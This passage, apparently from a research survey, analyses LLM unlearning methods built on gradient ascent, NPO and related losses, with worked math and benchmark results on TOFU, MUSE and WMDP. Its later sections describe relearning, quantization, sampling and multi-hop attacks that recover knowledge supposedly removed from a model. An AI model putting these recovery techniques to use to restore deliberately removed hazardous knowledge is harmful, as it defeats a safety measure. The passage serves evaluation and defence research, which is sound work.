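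Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and a retained prompt receives 30% of each change to the forget-set prompt's logits. Both prompts have the same correct token. Once the model has forgotten that token on the forget-set prompt, each ascent step lowers its logit on the retained prompt by 0.3. With a retain-loss weight of $\lambda = 1$, the retain loss offsets this once $q$, the token's probability on the retained prompt, has dropped to 0.70. Tripling $\lambda$ raises this balance point to 0.90. But in both cases the token's logit on the forget-set prompt keeps falling by 0.91 per step. The retain loss therefore limits the damage to the retained prompt without stopping the ascent, which can still damage text that the retain set doesn't cover.

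Results with gradient difference vary accordingly. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) used the same GPT-Neo models and forgetting thresholds as Jang and colleagues, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. With the retain loss, the smallest model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 17.8 to 54.2, compared with 578 under ascent alone. The largest model's perplexity rose from 10.4 to 17.9 with or without the retain loss. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that a retain loss raised the utility of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the 5% task of TOFU from 0.008 to 0.453, still well below the retrained model's 0.599. On the *Harry Potter* novels in MUSE, the score for retained knowledge was 0.004 out of 1 even with the retain loss.

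A KL penalty can fail in the same way. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined the same penalty with ascent and, separately, with NPO, whose gradient shrinks as unlearning proceeds. The table shows their TOFU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are different measures from the benchmark's own two scores.

| Authors to forget | Ascent: utility | Ascent: forgetting | NPO: utility | NPO: forgetting |
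|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.8 | 68.7 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| 5% | 20.1 | 5.4 | 57.7 | 73.4 |
| 10% | 54.4 | 11.2 | 57.0 | 70.4 |

The two methods score about the same on the 1% task, which takes few updates. On the larger tasks, ascent scores far lower on forgetting, but a model can score low even if it hasn't retained the answers. The forgetting score is a harmonic mean that includes the variety of tokens in the output, so a model that repeats one word can score close to zero. The model scored 3.2 before unlearning because it had retained everything, and it probably scored 5.4 after ascent because its output had broken down.

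Automatically raising the weight of the retain loss also failed to contain plain gradient ascent. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' method, BLADE, runs a few ordinary training steps on the retain set before each forgetting step and raises the weight of the retain loss whenever that loss exceeds a limit. With BLADE's own forgetting loss, the score for retained knowledge on the *Harry Potter* novels was 0.658. Replacing that loss with gradient ascent, with everything else unchanged, lowered the score to 0.060. This was a single run with settings chosen for the original loss, but it suggests that even an adaptive weight can respond too slowly to offset gradient ascent, whose updates never weaken.

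Another option is to take smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) use the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_r(\theta_t) + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_f(\theta_t), \qquad 0 \le c < 1$$

and sometimes also add noise to the weights. The push on a forgotten token becomes $c(1-p)$. With $c = 0.1$ it is ten times weaker than before, but it is just as constant, so the same movement takes about ten times as many steps. The ratio between the two steps is what matters under AdamW, because scaling down ascent on its own would change almost nothing.

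Tran and Woo also prove an upper bound on the retain-set error. Without the added noise, the part of this bound that depends on $c$ is proportional to $(2+c)^2$, so it grows as ascent gets stronger. However, the proof assumes a convex loss and weights that stay within a fixed distance of one another, so it doesn't cover the runaway weight movement that makes ascent dangerous.

The experiments used image models. A ResNet50 classifier had to forget a random 30% of the Tiny ImageNet training images. After unlearning with the method without noise, it correctly classified 91.6% of the retained images and 54.7% of the forgotten ones. A retrained model scored 93.0% and 47.0%, and further training on the retain set alone gave 88.8% and 60.9%. The weak ascent term therefore brought both accuracies closer to the retrained model's, though neither matched.

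### Pushes that fade

The ascent term itself can be changed so that its push shrinks as the model forgets. One candidate is the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p) = p$$

so each step lowers the logit by $p$ instead of $1-p$. This reverses the pattern of plain ascent.

| Target's probability | Push under plain ascent | Push under unlikelihood |
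|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

In the earlier four-token example, one unlikelihood step lowers the target's probability from 0.90 to 0.70, whereas plain ascent needs about six steps. After 20 steps the target's probability is 0.030, for a loss of 3.5, compared with 22 under ascent. The next most likely token still gains most of the lost probability and ends at 0.89, but the other two keep about 0.08 between them. The squeezing effect is much weaker because the updates shrink as the target's probability falls.

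Making the updates shrink as the target's probability falls still doesn't steer that probability to the value a retrained model would give it. Unlikelihood slows down near zero whatever that value is. If the value is 0.40, unlikelihood passes it between the second and third steps.

Confidence-weighted ascent, from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, multiplies each token's term by a power of its current probability:

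$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\sum_t p_t^{\alpha}\,\log p_t$$

The software has to treat the weight $p_t^\alpha$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, with $\alpha = 1$, the push would reverse below a probability of 0.37 and the model would start to relearn the token. With the weight held constant, the push is $p^\alpha(1-p)$. At the study's setting of $\alpha = 5$, this is 0.059 when $p$ is 0.9 but only 0.000009 when $p$ is 0.1, so the method almost stops lowering a token's probability once the token is no longer likely. The study compares this to early stopping applied to each token separately.

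On the 5% task of TOFU with Llama-2-7B and a KL penalty, the weighted version kept a model utility of 0.64, the same as before unlearning. Plain ascent with the same penalty scored 0.00 and NPO 0.53. But the weighted version had the worst forget quality of the three, with a p-value of about $8 \times 10^{-8}$, compared with $4 \times 10^{-6}$ for ascent and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for NPO. All three are far below the 0.05 needed to pass. With the smaller Phi-1.5 model and the same $\alpha$, the weighted version passed easily, with a p-value of 0.27. The weight evidently prevents collapse but does not reliably make the model match a retrained one.

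Cha and colleagues propose the inverted hinge loss, which compares the target with the most likely alternative, whose probability is $p^*$:

$$L = 1 + p - p^*$$

This loss lies between 0 and 2. One step lowers the target's logit by $p(1+p^*-p)$, which shrinks towards zero as the model forgets, and raises the alternative's logit by $p^*(1+p-p^*)$. The other logits rise while the target is more probable than the alternative and fall once it is less probable.

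The push on the alternative lasts longer than the push on the target. If the target's probability has fallen to 0.001 and the alternative's is 0.5, each step lowers the target's logit by only 0.0015 but raises the alternative's by 0.25. The loss reaches its minimum only when the alternative has all the probability. In this respect the loss rewards the squeezing effect, but its gradient approaches zero as it gets there. The replacement is also a word that was already plausible under the model, which may help to keep the text fluent.

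With a retain loss, the inverted hinge left the smallest GPT-Neo model with a perplexity of 18.1, barely above the original 17.8, and raised its dialogue score from 9.4 to 10.3. Gradient difference left the same model with a perplexity of 54.2 and a dialogue score of 5.9. Both methods used the same retain set and ran until they met the same forgetting thresholds, so this is good evidence that the form of the ascent term matters. The inverted hinge also took an average of 17.2 passes, as many as plain ascent took in the same model, so the number of updates alone doesn't explain the damage from ascent.

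Limiting the ascent can also leave the model remembering too much of the forget set. Cha and colleagues repeated the test with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. After 20 passes with the inverted hinge, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still predicted 44.6% of the forget-set tokens correctly, above the threshold of about 33%. Starting the added matrices from the weights that mattered most for the forget set reduced this to 29.6% in 13 passes.

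### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from DPO by dropping the preferred answer and keeping only the rejected one. For a forget-set answer $y$ to a question $x$, it minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

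$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta + p_0(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

At the start, $p_\theta$ equals $p_0$ and the weight $W$ is 1, so the first update is the same as in gradient ascent. The weight then falls as the answer becomes less likely. The push on each token is $W(1-p)$.

These probabilities are for the whole answer, so small changes in token probabilities compound. If the probability of each token in a 20-token answer drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the answer becomes about ten times less likely. The weight is then 0.17 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.88 with $\beta = 0.1$.

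As $\beta$ approaches 0, NPO turns into plain ascent. Let $r$ be the logarithm of $p_\theta/p_0$. For small $\beta$,

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta r}\right) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + r$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, and $r$ differs from the ascent objective only by the constant $\log p_0$, so the gradients become identical. With $\beta = 0.001$, an answer that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.99. $\beta$ therefore controls how much the model must forget before the ascent slows down, and plain ascent has no such setting.

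Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, and only those based on NPO achieved a forget quality above 0.05 on the 5% task. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but a weight of 5 lowered forget quality again. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, which would bring the model closer to a retrained one. With retain weights of 5 and 12, the method also exceeded the 0.05 threshold when the model had to forget 50% and 90% of the authors.

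A counterweight therefore helps much more when the push it opposes fades. In the two-token example above, the retained token would recover if the push faded, but constant ascent holds it down at the balance point.

Using one weight for a whole answer is still crude, because some tokens may be forgotten long before others. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* calculated the NPO weight for each token separately and raised utility on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B from 0.53 to 0.63. The token version also used a larger $\beta$ (4 instead of 0.5), so the per-token weighting may not account for the whole gain. The study also found that NPO's weights, besides stopping the run early, tended to be larger for examples whose removal did little harm to other text, although there were many exceptions.

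NPO doesn't always protect related knowledge. Zare Zade and colleagues made a model forget real people it had learned about in its original training, with a KL penalty on facts about similar people. Utility on the similar people fell from 61.4 to 27.3 with NPO and to 43.7 with ascent. Accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 75.5% to 67.1% with NPO and to 24.0% with ascent. NPO's shrinking gradient seems to have protected abilities far from the forget set more than those close to it.

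### Changed targets

The methods so far still drive the target's probability towards zero. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, instead mix the forget-set text with normal text on similar subjects. Their smoothed gradient ascent gives each forget-set example and its $K-1$ normal examples the training coefficients

$$-\left(1-\frac{K-1}{K}r\right) \;\text{ for the example to forget}, \qquad -\frac{r}{K}\;\text{ for each normal example}$$

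Examples with a negative coefficient get gradient ascent, and the rest get ordinary training if their coefficient is positive. At $r = 0$ the method is plain ascent. With $K = 3$ and $r = -0.6$, the coefficients are −1.4 for the example to forget and +0.2 for each normal example. The paper's equations are inconsistent about the sign of $r$. Under this definition, though, only a negative $r$ trains the model on normal text, and the best results often came from negative values.

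In this example, the push on a forgotten token is $1.4(1-p)$, which is stronger than in plain ascent and doesn't shrink as $p$ falls. The method works by offsetting the ascent with carefully chosen text, despite the reference to label smoothing.

The results of smoothed ascent also suggest that it acts as a counterweight. On the first *Harry Potter* novel, plain ascent raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B on Wikipedia text from 16 to about $10^{71}$, an average loss of 164 per token. Smoothed ascent with $r = -2$ reduced this to about 670,000, which still leaves the model useless. Llama-2-7B did much better, with a perplexity of 11.5 at $r = -0.4$, compared with 47.3 under plain ascent and 9.0 before unlearning. On the news articles in MUSE, the score for retained knowledge rose from 0 to 1.9 out of 100. Pang and colleagues count this as a pass because they require only a nonzero score, but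 the retrained model scored 55.0.

The choice of normal text also mattered. On TOFU's 1% task, smoothed ascent that used similar questions from the retain set as normal text never raised Llama-2-7B's forget quality above 0.007, the same as plain ascent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the normal text, forget quality reached 0.27 at $r = -4$.

The clamped entropy loss in BLADE sets a target that stops the ascent completely. At each of the $N$ positions in the forget-set text, it raises the entropy $H$ of the model's predictions, but only up to a fixed share $\tau$ of the maximum:

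$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Once a position reaches the limit, its gradient is exactly zero. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and $\tau = 0.5$, the updates stop when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 179 tokens.

Below the limit, a step lowers the logit of token $i$ by $p_i(\log p_i + H)$, whether or not $i$ is the target. If an unrelated word starts to dominate, the loss lowers its logit too. This works against the squeezing effect, which the other losses only slow down or, with the inverted hinge, encourage.

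On the 5% task of TOFU, BLADE kept a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at a utility of 0.597, almost equal to the retrained model's 0.599. However, the BLADE model gave the forgotten answers a probability of 0.015, compared with 0.127 for the retrained model, and its output had a word overlap with them of 0.05, compared with 0.38. Training for high entropy at every position is wrong for ordinary words such as "was".

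Having a reachable target may matter more than reducing the push to exactly zero. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed the clamp by setting $\tau = 1$, retained knowledge on the *Harry Potter* novels fell only from 0.658 to 0.604, compared with 0.060 under plain ascent. Without the clamp, the push still fades as the predictions approach a uniform distribution. In the same setup, NPO preserved retained knowledge, but the model could still recite almost all of the text it was meant to forget. NPO's first updates on memorised tokens are as weak as those of plain ascent, so the repair steps may have cancelled them before the model began to forget.

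A target can also reverse the push when the model has forgotten too much. Zare Zade and colleagues make a copy of the original model with flattened attention, the mechanism that sets the weight given to each earlier token, and train the model to match the copy's predictions on the forget set. If the copy gives a token a probability of $p_T$, the downward push on its logit is $p - p_T$. With $p_T = 0.2$, the push is 0.7 at a probability of 0.9, zero at 0.2, and −0.199 at 0.001, so a probability that has fallen below the target rises again. Flattening the attention made factual words much less likely than grammatical ones, as retraining would, although the copy is only a guess at what a retrained model would predict. On the 5% task, with a KL penalty, this method scored 74.2 for utility and 77.8 for forgetting.

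### Suppressed knowledge and relearning

An objection to updates that shrink during unlearning is that they may stop when the model no longer gives an answer but could still easily recover it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a model still stated one fact in different words after NPO, without further training.

A relearning attack tests for hidden knowledge by fine-tuning the unlearned model on the forgotten text. In the four-token example, after 20 steps of unlearning, ordinary training restores the target's probability to more than 0.5 in three steps if the method was unlikelihood and about 12 if it was plain ascent. The extra steps come from the same overshoot that ruins the model's other predictions, so they are weak evidence that plain ascent is safer. Fast relearning alone doesn't prove that anything was hidden, because a retrained model that gave the target a probability of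 0.05 could also learn it in about three steps.

Tran and Woo measure relearning by adding up how far the error on the forget set remains above its minimum during $K$ steps of fine-tuning:

$$\mathrm{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi_{\min}\big]$$

A higher value means slower relearning. For convex losses and gradient descent, the full delay is provably at most the starting excess loss multiplied by the condition number, which is the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its smallest. Ascent raises the starting excess loss without limit, while an unlearning loss that fades or stops raises it much less. Because this is only an upper limit on the delay, a model with a very high loss could still relearn quickly.

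Tran and Woo's own results don't show that ascent protects against relearning. They added ascent to two methods for removing nudity from the image generator Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the models to bring the nudity back. The relearning delay fell from 538 to 527 for one method and from 530 to 524 for the other. These differences are small, and they come from image models fine-tuned with the Adam optimiser rather than the gradient descent in the theorem. Tran and Woo also tried to raise the condition number by repeatedly mixing random noise into the weights. This increased the delay for image classifiers but not for Stable Diffusion.

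Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that BLADE gets worse under relearning attacks. They think the updates move the model just far enough to remove the forgotten tokens, with no safety margin, as one would expect when the gradient becomes exactly zero. They argue that such an attacker needs both the model's weights and the original forget set, and report that BLADE resisted paraphrased questions and prompts designed to bypass safeguards. They suggest setting different entropy limits for tokens that are more or less entangled with retained knowledge, but have not tested this.

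That reply is strongest for a model available only through an online service. If the weights are public, someone who has part of the forget set could fine-tune the model on that part and check whether it recovers the rest. Giving the same fine-tuning to a model retrained without the forget set, and comparing the two, would separate knowledge that survived unlearning from what the fine-tuning taught. It would also show whether plain ascent removes more knowledge than the fading losses do or only makes relearning slower.

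## Why new methods are still compared with gradient ascent

Researchers who propose a new unlearning loss usually report gradient ascent's scores beside their own, even though they expect it to collapse. They do this partly because gradient ascent is easy to implement and run. It only requires flipping the sign of the loss, needs only the forget set, and has no settings beyond the learning rate and the length of the run.

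Many later losses modify gradient ascent. Gradient difference adds a retain loss, while NPO and confidence-weighted ascent multiply the gradient by a weight. Removing the retain loss or fixing the weight at 1 gives gradient ascent again. Comparing one of these methods with gradient ascent can therefore show what the change contributed, provided that everything else stays the same.

TOFU helped make comparison with gradient ascent routine. Maini and colleagues tested four methods: ascent on its own, ascent with a retain loss, ascent with a KL penalty, and training the model to answer "I do not know". They called all four "weak methods" that "serve as motivating baselines" for better ones. Some of the models were writing gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even when the method used retain data. A model trained with ascent and a KL penalty began an answer about an author's career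 sensibly but ended it with "running running running".

Shared code has kept gradient ascent in use as a baseline. The OpenUnlearning toolkit from Dorna and colleagues puts the common benchmarks, methods and metrics in one repository, and its comparison covers eight methods and ten metrics. Ascent with a retain loss did well on forgetting but very badly on privacy, so its rank depends heavily on whether privacy is included. Yin and colleagues took their fine-tuned models and official scores from the toolkit, and Li and colleagues followed its advice on choosing between runs.

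### Ascent's scores in 2026

New papers still include gradient ascent as a baseline, often alongside stronger methods. *BalDRO* (2026) compares its method with ascent and gradient difference, and tests the method as an addition to NPO and two newer losses. *CALIBURN* (2026) runs ascent with and without a KL penalty on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

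In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark that tests whether a model can still reach a forgotten fact indirectly. For example, a model that no longer says a man was a French citizen might still know on which continent he held citizenship. They wrote six types of multi-hop questions, which combine two or more facts, and tried to recover the forgotten answers with three attacks. The first samples five answers and succeeds if any is right, the second repeats the key words of the question, and the third rounds the model's weights to 4 bits.

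The table shows the results for ascent. The loss columns give the share of the original model's accuracy that disappeared, and the recovery columns give the share of forgotten answers to direct questions that came back.

| Model | Loss, direct questions | Loss, multi-hop (lowest to highest type) | Recovered by sampling | Recovered by repetition | Recovered by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 33.3–88.6% | 42.4% | 51.9% | 85.7% |
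| Qwen3 14B | 29.3% | 7.4–84.0% | 18.0% | 8.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 17.6% | 17.6–55.5% | 82.6% | 95.0% | 77.7% |

On direct questions, gradient ascent removed more knowledge from the Llama model than any of the five other methods, though it beat NPO by only 0.1 points. On the largest Qwen model, it ranked fifth of six. In all three models, unlearning was least effective on answers the model could reach by ruling out the alternatives.

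The earlier tests of quantization could not show whether it restores knowledge removed by ascent, because ascent alone had already destroyed the model. Qian and colleagues tuned ascent to avoid collapse, and the last column shows that quantization then restored about four fifths of what ascent had removed. In the Llama model, only about 10% of the original answers stayed forgotten. Ascent gentle enough to avoid collapse can therefore leave most of the knowledge recoverable.

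A single ascent step can do much better than the usual baseline if it accounts for the retained data. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) computes the forget-set gradient once and divides it by an estimate of the curvature on the retain set. This is nearly the same correction as the one in the retraining formula in the theory section.

On TOFU's 10% task with Llama-2-7B, one such step gave a forget quality of 0.85 and a model utility of 0.57. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model as a reference, scored 0.02 and 0.52 on the same two measures, and ordinary ascent scored $2 \times 10^{-16}$ and 0.63. These results are good evidence that raising the loss on the forget set is not a mistake in itself, and that much of the trouble with ordinary ascent comes from the direction and number of its steps.

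In a test with the smaller Phi-1.5, however, the most detailed curvature estimate for this step took about as long to compute as retraining. A simpler estimate was faster and worked about as well. A high forget quality also didn't guarantee fluent text. On the 5% task, when asked what genre an author called Hina Ameen writes in, the model answered with a string of names ending in "Hina, Hina, Hina".

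### A competition entry built on ascent

Lai and Chen (2025), in *NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used gradient ascent as their competition entry rather than as a baseline. SemEval is an annual series of language processing competitions, and Task 4 asked entrants to make a model forget invented stories, invented biographies with phone numbers and home addresses, and real documents from its training data.

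Their loss combined ascent, weighted at 0.2, with a KL penalty on the retain set, weighted at 1. They used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, batches of 32 and up to 500 steps. The organisers supplied a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but Lai and Chen had too little computing power for it and used the 1-billion-parameter version.

The entry came 15th of 24. Its final score of 0.351 was the average of three parts:

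- 0.229 on MMLU, slightly below what guessing gives and well below the organisers' minimum of 0.371
- 0.824 for resistance to a membership inference attack
- 0.0 for the unlearning tasks themselves

The last part is a harmonic mean of twelve scores for what the model forgot and what it kept, so a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Resistance to the attack, which Lai and Chen take as proof that the forgetting worked, accounted for 78% of the final score. But a model that predicts every text badly can also resist such an attack, as happened with gradient ascent alone on MUSE.

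They attribute the lost utility to the small model and to limited GPU memory, which meant they had to use smaller batches and couldn't add a loss term that trains on random answers. They also say that they did only limited tuning, and that retained abilities were more fragile than forgetting.

The loss probably contributed to the damage as well. A weight of 0.2 cuts the push on a forgotten token to a fifth, but the push never fades. The run could also last eight times as many updates as the original TOFU runs on the 10% task, at five times the learning rate. Lai and Chen don't report the model's MMLU score before unlearning, so it is hard to say how much damage ascent did.

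### Leaving ascent out

Some researchers now think gradient ascent is no longer a useful baseline. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* finds that gradient-based methods dominate the field because they work with existing training software and scale to large models, but it also cites recent findings that challenge the use of gradient ascent as a foundation for unlearning.

Yin and colleagues go further and exclude plain ascent from their 14-method comparison as "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". Their main measurement is a margin, the difference in log probability between the correct token and its strongest competitor at the position in each answer where the model is least certain. In the retrained 1-billion-parameter model, the average margin on the forgotten answers was −4.01, which makes the competitor about 55 times as likely as the correct token. The 14 methods ended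 with margins between −2.33 and −0.14, which make the competitor roughly 10 times and 1.2 times as likely, respectively. Under ascent, the margin fell towards minus infinity within tens of steps, and model utility was 0.000 when they scored the model.

These figures justify leaving the collapsed model out of a ranking. They are weaker evidence about ascent that stops early, because the loss on retained text exploded within tens of updates and the utility score was measured on the collapsed model. The comparison also keeps gradient difference, whose push on a forgotten token is as constant as gradient ascent's. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the retain loss kept gradient difference's utility at 0.470.

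An early-stopped gradient ascent run would have been a useful comparison for margin calibration, the method that Yin and colleagues propose. Margin calibration continues training an unlearned model with a loss that doesn't fade when a token becomes improbable, plus a KL penalty on ordinary instructions. It made the models much harder to retrain on the forgotten answers, but the average margin ended 30.8 below the retrained model's, and average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11. Ascent makes a similar but more severe tradeoff, so a few steps of ascent from the same starting point, with the same KL penalty, would show how much the new loss adds.

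### Memorising first, then moving the other way

*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* proposes to do without loss maximisation altogether. It first trains the model to memorise the forget set even better, with a KL penalty that holds its predictions on the retain set in place. It then starts again from the original weights $\theta_0$ and moves them in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{mem}})$$

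Here $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ denotes the weights after memorising, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move the original weights in the opposite direction. If memorising raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, then $\alpha = 4$ lowers it from 0.50 to 0.42.

The method is closer to ascent than it looks. Suppose the memorising stage is one plain descent step of size $\eta$ on the forget set. Then $\theta_{\text{mem}} = \theta_0 - \eta\nabla L_f(\theta_0)$, and the formula gives

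$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\eta\,\nabla L_f(\theta_0)$$

which is one ascent step of size $\alpha\eta$. Over a longer run they differ. Descent has a lower limit to approach, so the memorising stage can settle, and the final move is only $\alpha$ times as long as the distance it covered. The study also proves that descent avoids collapse, but the theorem covers the memorising stage rather than the weights after extrapolation.

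The table shows its main TOFU results with Llama-2-7B. The last column is the word overlap with the forgotten answers.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 0.014 | 0.633 | 0.49 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 0.017 | 0.630 | 0.53 |
| Extrapolation, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.018 | 0.636 | 0.47 |
| Extrapolation, $\alpha = 4$ | 0.063 | 0.650 | 0.47 |
| Extrapolation, $\alpha = 8$ | 0.032 | 0.642 | 0.47 |
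| Extrapolation, averaged over the run | 0.068 | 0.653 | 0.44 |
| Retrained | 1.000 | 0.627 | 0.41 |

The best versions narrowly pass the threshold of 0.05, and $\alpha = 4$ is the only one of the five values that passes without further additions. Ascent was tested at one setting and, unlike extrapolation, used no retain data. Without the KL penalty, the study's own method scored within 0.01 of ascent on each of twelve TOFU scores. So on this benchmark the advantage seems to come more from the penalty and the choice of $\alpha$ than from replacing ascent with descent.

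The results on the news articles in MUSE are more impressive. The averaged version scored 54.8 for retained knowledge, compared with 55.0 for the retrained model and 0 for gradient ascent. It also scored 0.8 on questions about the forgotten articles, where the retrained model scored 33.1, so it lost far more of that knowledge than it would have through retraining.

However, the MUSE comparison may not have tested every method under the same conditions. The study describes ten passes for every method, but its scores for ascent with a retain loss or a KL penalty match the original MUSE results to the decimal. These scores probably come from the benchmark, which used a different rule for when to stop each run.

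### What a win over ascent shows

Gradient ascent has produced very different models in different experiments. In the TOFU comparison above, the model kept its utility but forgot too little. McKinney and colleagues report a similar result on the 10% task, where the unlearned model's utility was higher than the retrained model's 0.61, but its overlap with the answers it was meant to forget was still 0.59. But utility fell to zero in the runs by Zhang and colleagues on the 5% task and by Yin and colleagues on the 10% task.

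Beating the first kind of model shows that a new method causes more forgetting, and beating the second kind shows that it does less damage. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons hasn't shown that its method offers a better trade-off between forgetting and damage.

The length of the run can account for much of a new method's lead over gradient ascent. On TOFU's 1% task, Zhang and colleagues saw ascent peak at the sixth of about 12 updates. If researchers score every method after the last update, the new method's lead includes whatever ascent lost in the second half of the run. NPO's results depend less on when the run ends. This stability is useful, but the best model from partway through the ascent run could still be as good as NPO's.

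The learning rate can even reverse the result. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested nine methods on models that handle both images and text. These included KL minimisation, which is TOFU's name for ascent with a KL penalty, and RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on the material to forget. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU clearly won and KL minimisation seemed to do nothing, but at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL minimisation won by a wide margin. The study found that most existing benchmarks use the same configuration for every method.

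### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would tune ascent's learning rate, using as many runs as the new method gets. Li and colleagues tried 7 settings for gradient difference, 12 for NPO, 20 for SimNPO and 21 for RMU, but ran ascent only on the default schedule because it has no special settings to tune. Shkabrii and colleagues tuned ascent's learning rate on every benchmark because it is the only setting ascent has. In one test, they gave each method nine runs. For most methods, they combined three learning rates with three values of another setting, while for ascent they tried nine learning rates.

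The range of learning rates tried also matters. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tried four "for a fair comparison" and chose $10^{-4}$ for ascent on one of its two datasets. That was the lowest of the four, so an even lower rate might have worked better. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that a rate that looks best after one pass may be wrong for a longer run. On one benchmark, it therefore tunes other settings in short runs, then chooses the learning rate in runs of the final length.

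The table shows how six of these comparisons treated ascent.

| Comparison | Ascent's learning rate | Results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Same for all methods | The whole path over five passes |
| *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* | Same for all methods on TOFU | Last of ten passes |
| Li and colleagues | Default, no search | Best balance of forgetting and utility |
| *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* | Best of four | After one pass |
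| Qian and colleagues | Tuned for each model | A setting that forgets without collapse |
| Shkabrii and colleagues | Tuned on each benchmark | Runs across the whole trade-off |

Shkabrii and colleagues come closest to a fair test of gradient ascent because they tried nine learning rates. When the steps are small, a higher rate mostly moves the model further along the same path, so testing nine rates also tests nine stopping points. Maini and colleagues did not search for the best settings for ascent, but they plotted forget quality against utility after each pass, which shows when a run went wrong in a way that a table of final scores cannot.

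Someone also has to choose one point on that path, and choosing it in hindsight flatters ascent. A rule based on retained ability avoids this. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) mixes the weights from before and after unlearning:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

It sets $\alpha$ so that the mixed model performs nearly as well as the original on everything it should keep, then compares how much each method's mixed model has forgotten. A method that did a lot of damage gets a small $\alpha$, which undoes most of its changes. *GRU* (2025) applies this comparison to gradient ascent and NPO, with limits at 85%, 90% and 95% of the original performance, and reports that adding GRU improves both methods at every limit.

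The procedure doesn't need a retrained model, but it may underrate gradient ascent. The mixed weights lie on a straight line between the original and the collapsed model, while the training run may have followed a curve, so an early checkpoint could be better than any point on the line.

New methods should also be compared with baselines other than gradient ascent. A new loss needs to beat gradient difference and NPO, and now perhaps the single curvature-corrected step, with access to the same data. *CALIBURN* marks which of its baselines use retain data or other extra text, which makes unequal comparisons easy to spot. All methods need to be scored with the same code, because a difference in scoring code could decide the comparison by itself. Yin and colleagues scored the same 14 unlearned models with two programs and got an average utility of 0.44 from one and 0.27 from the other.
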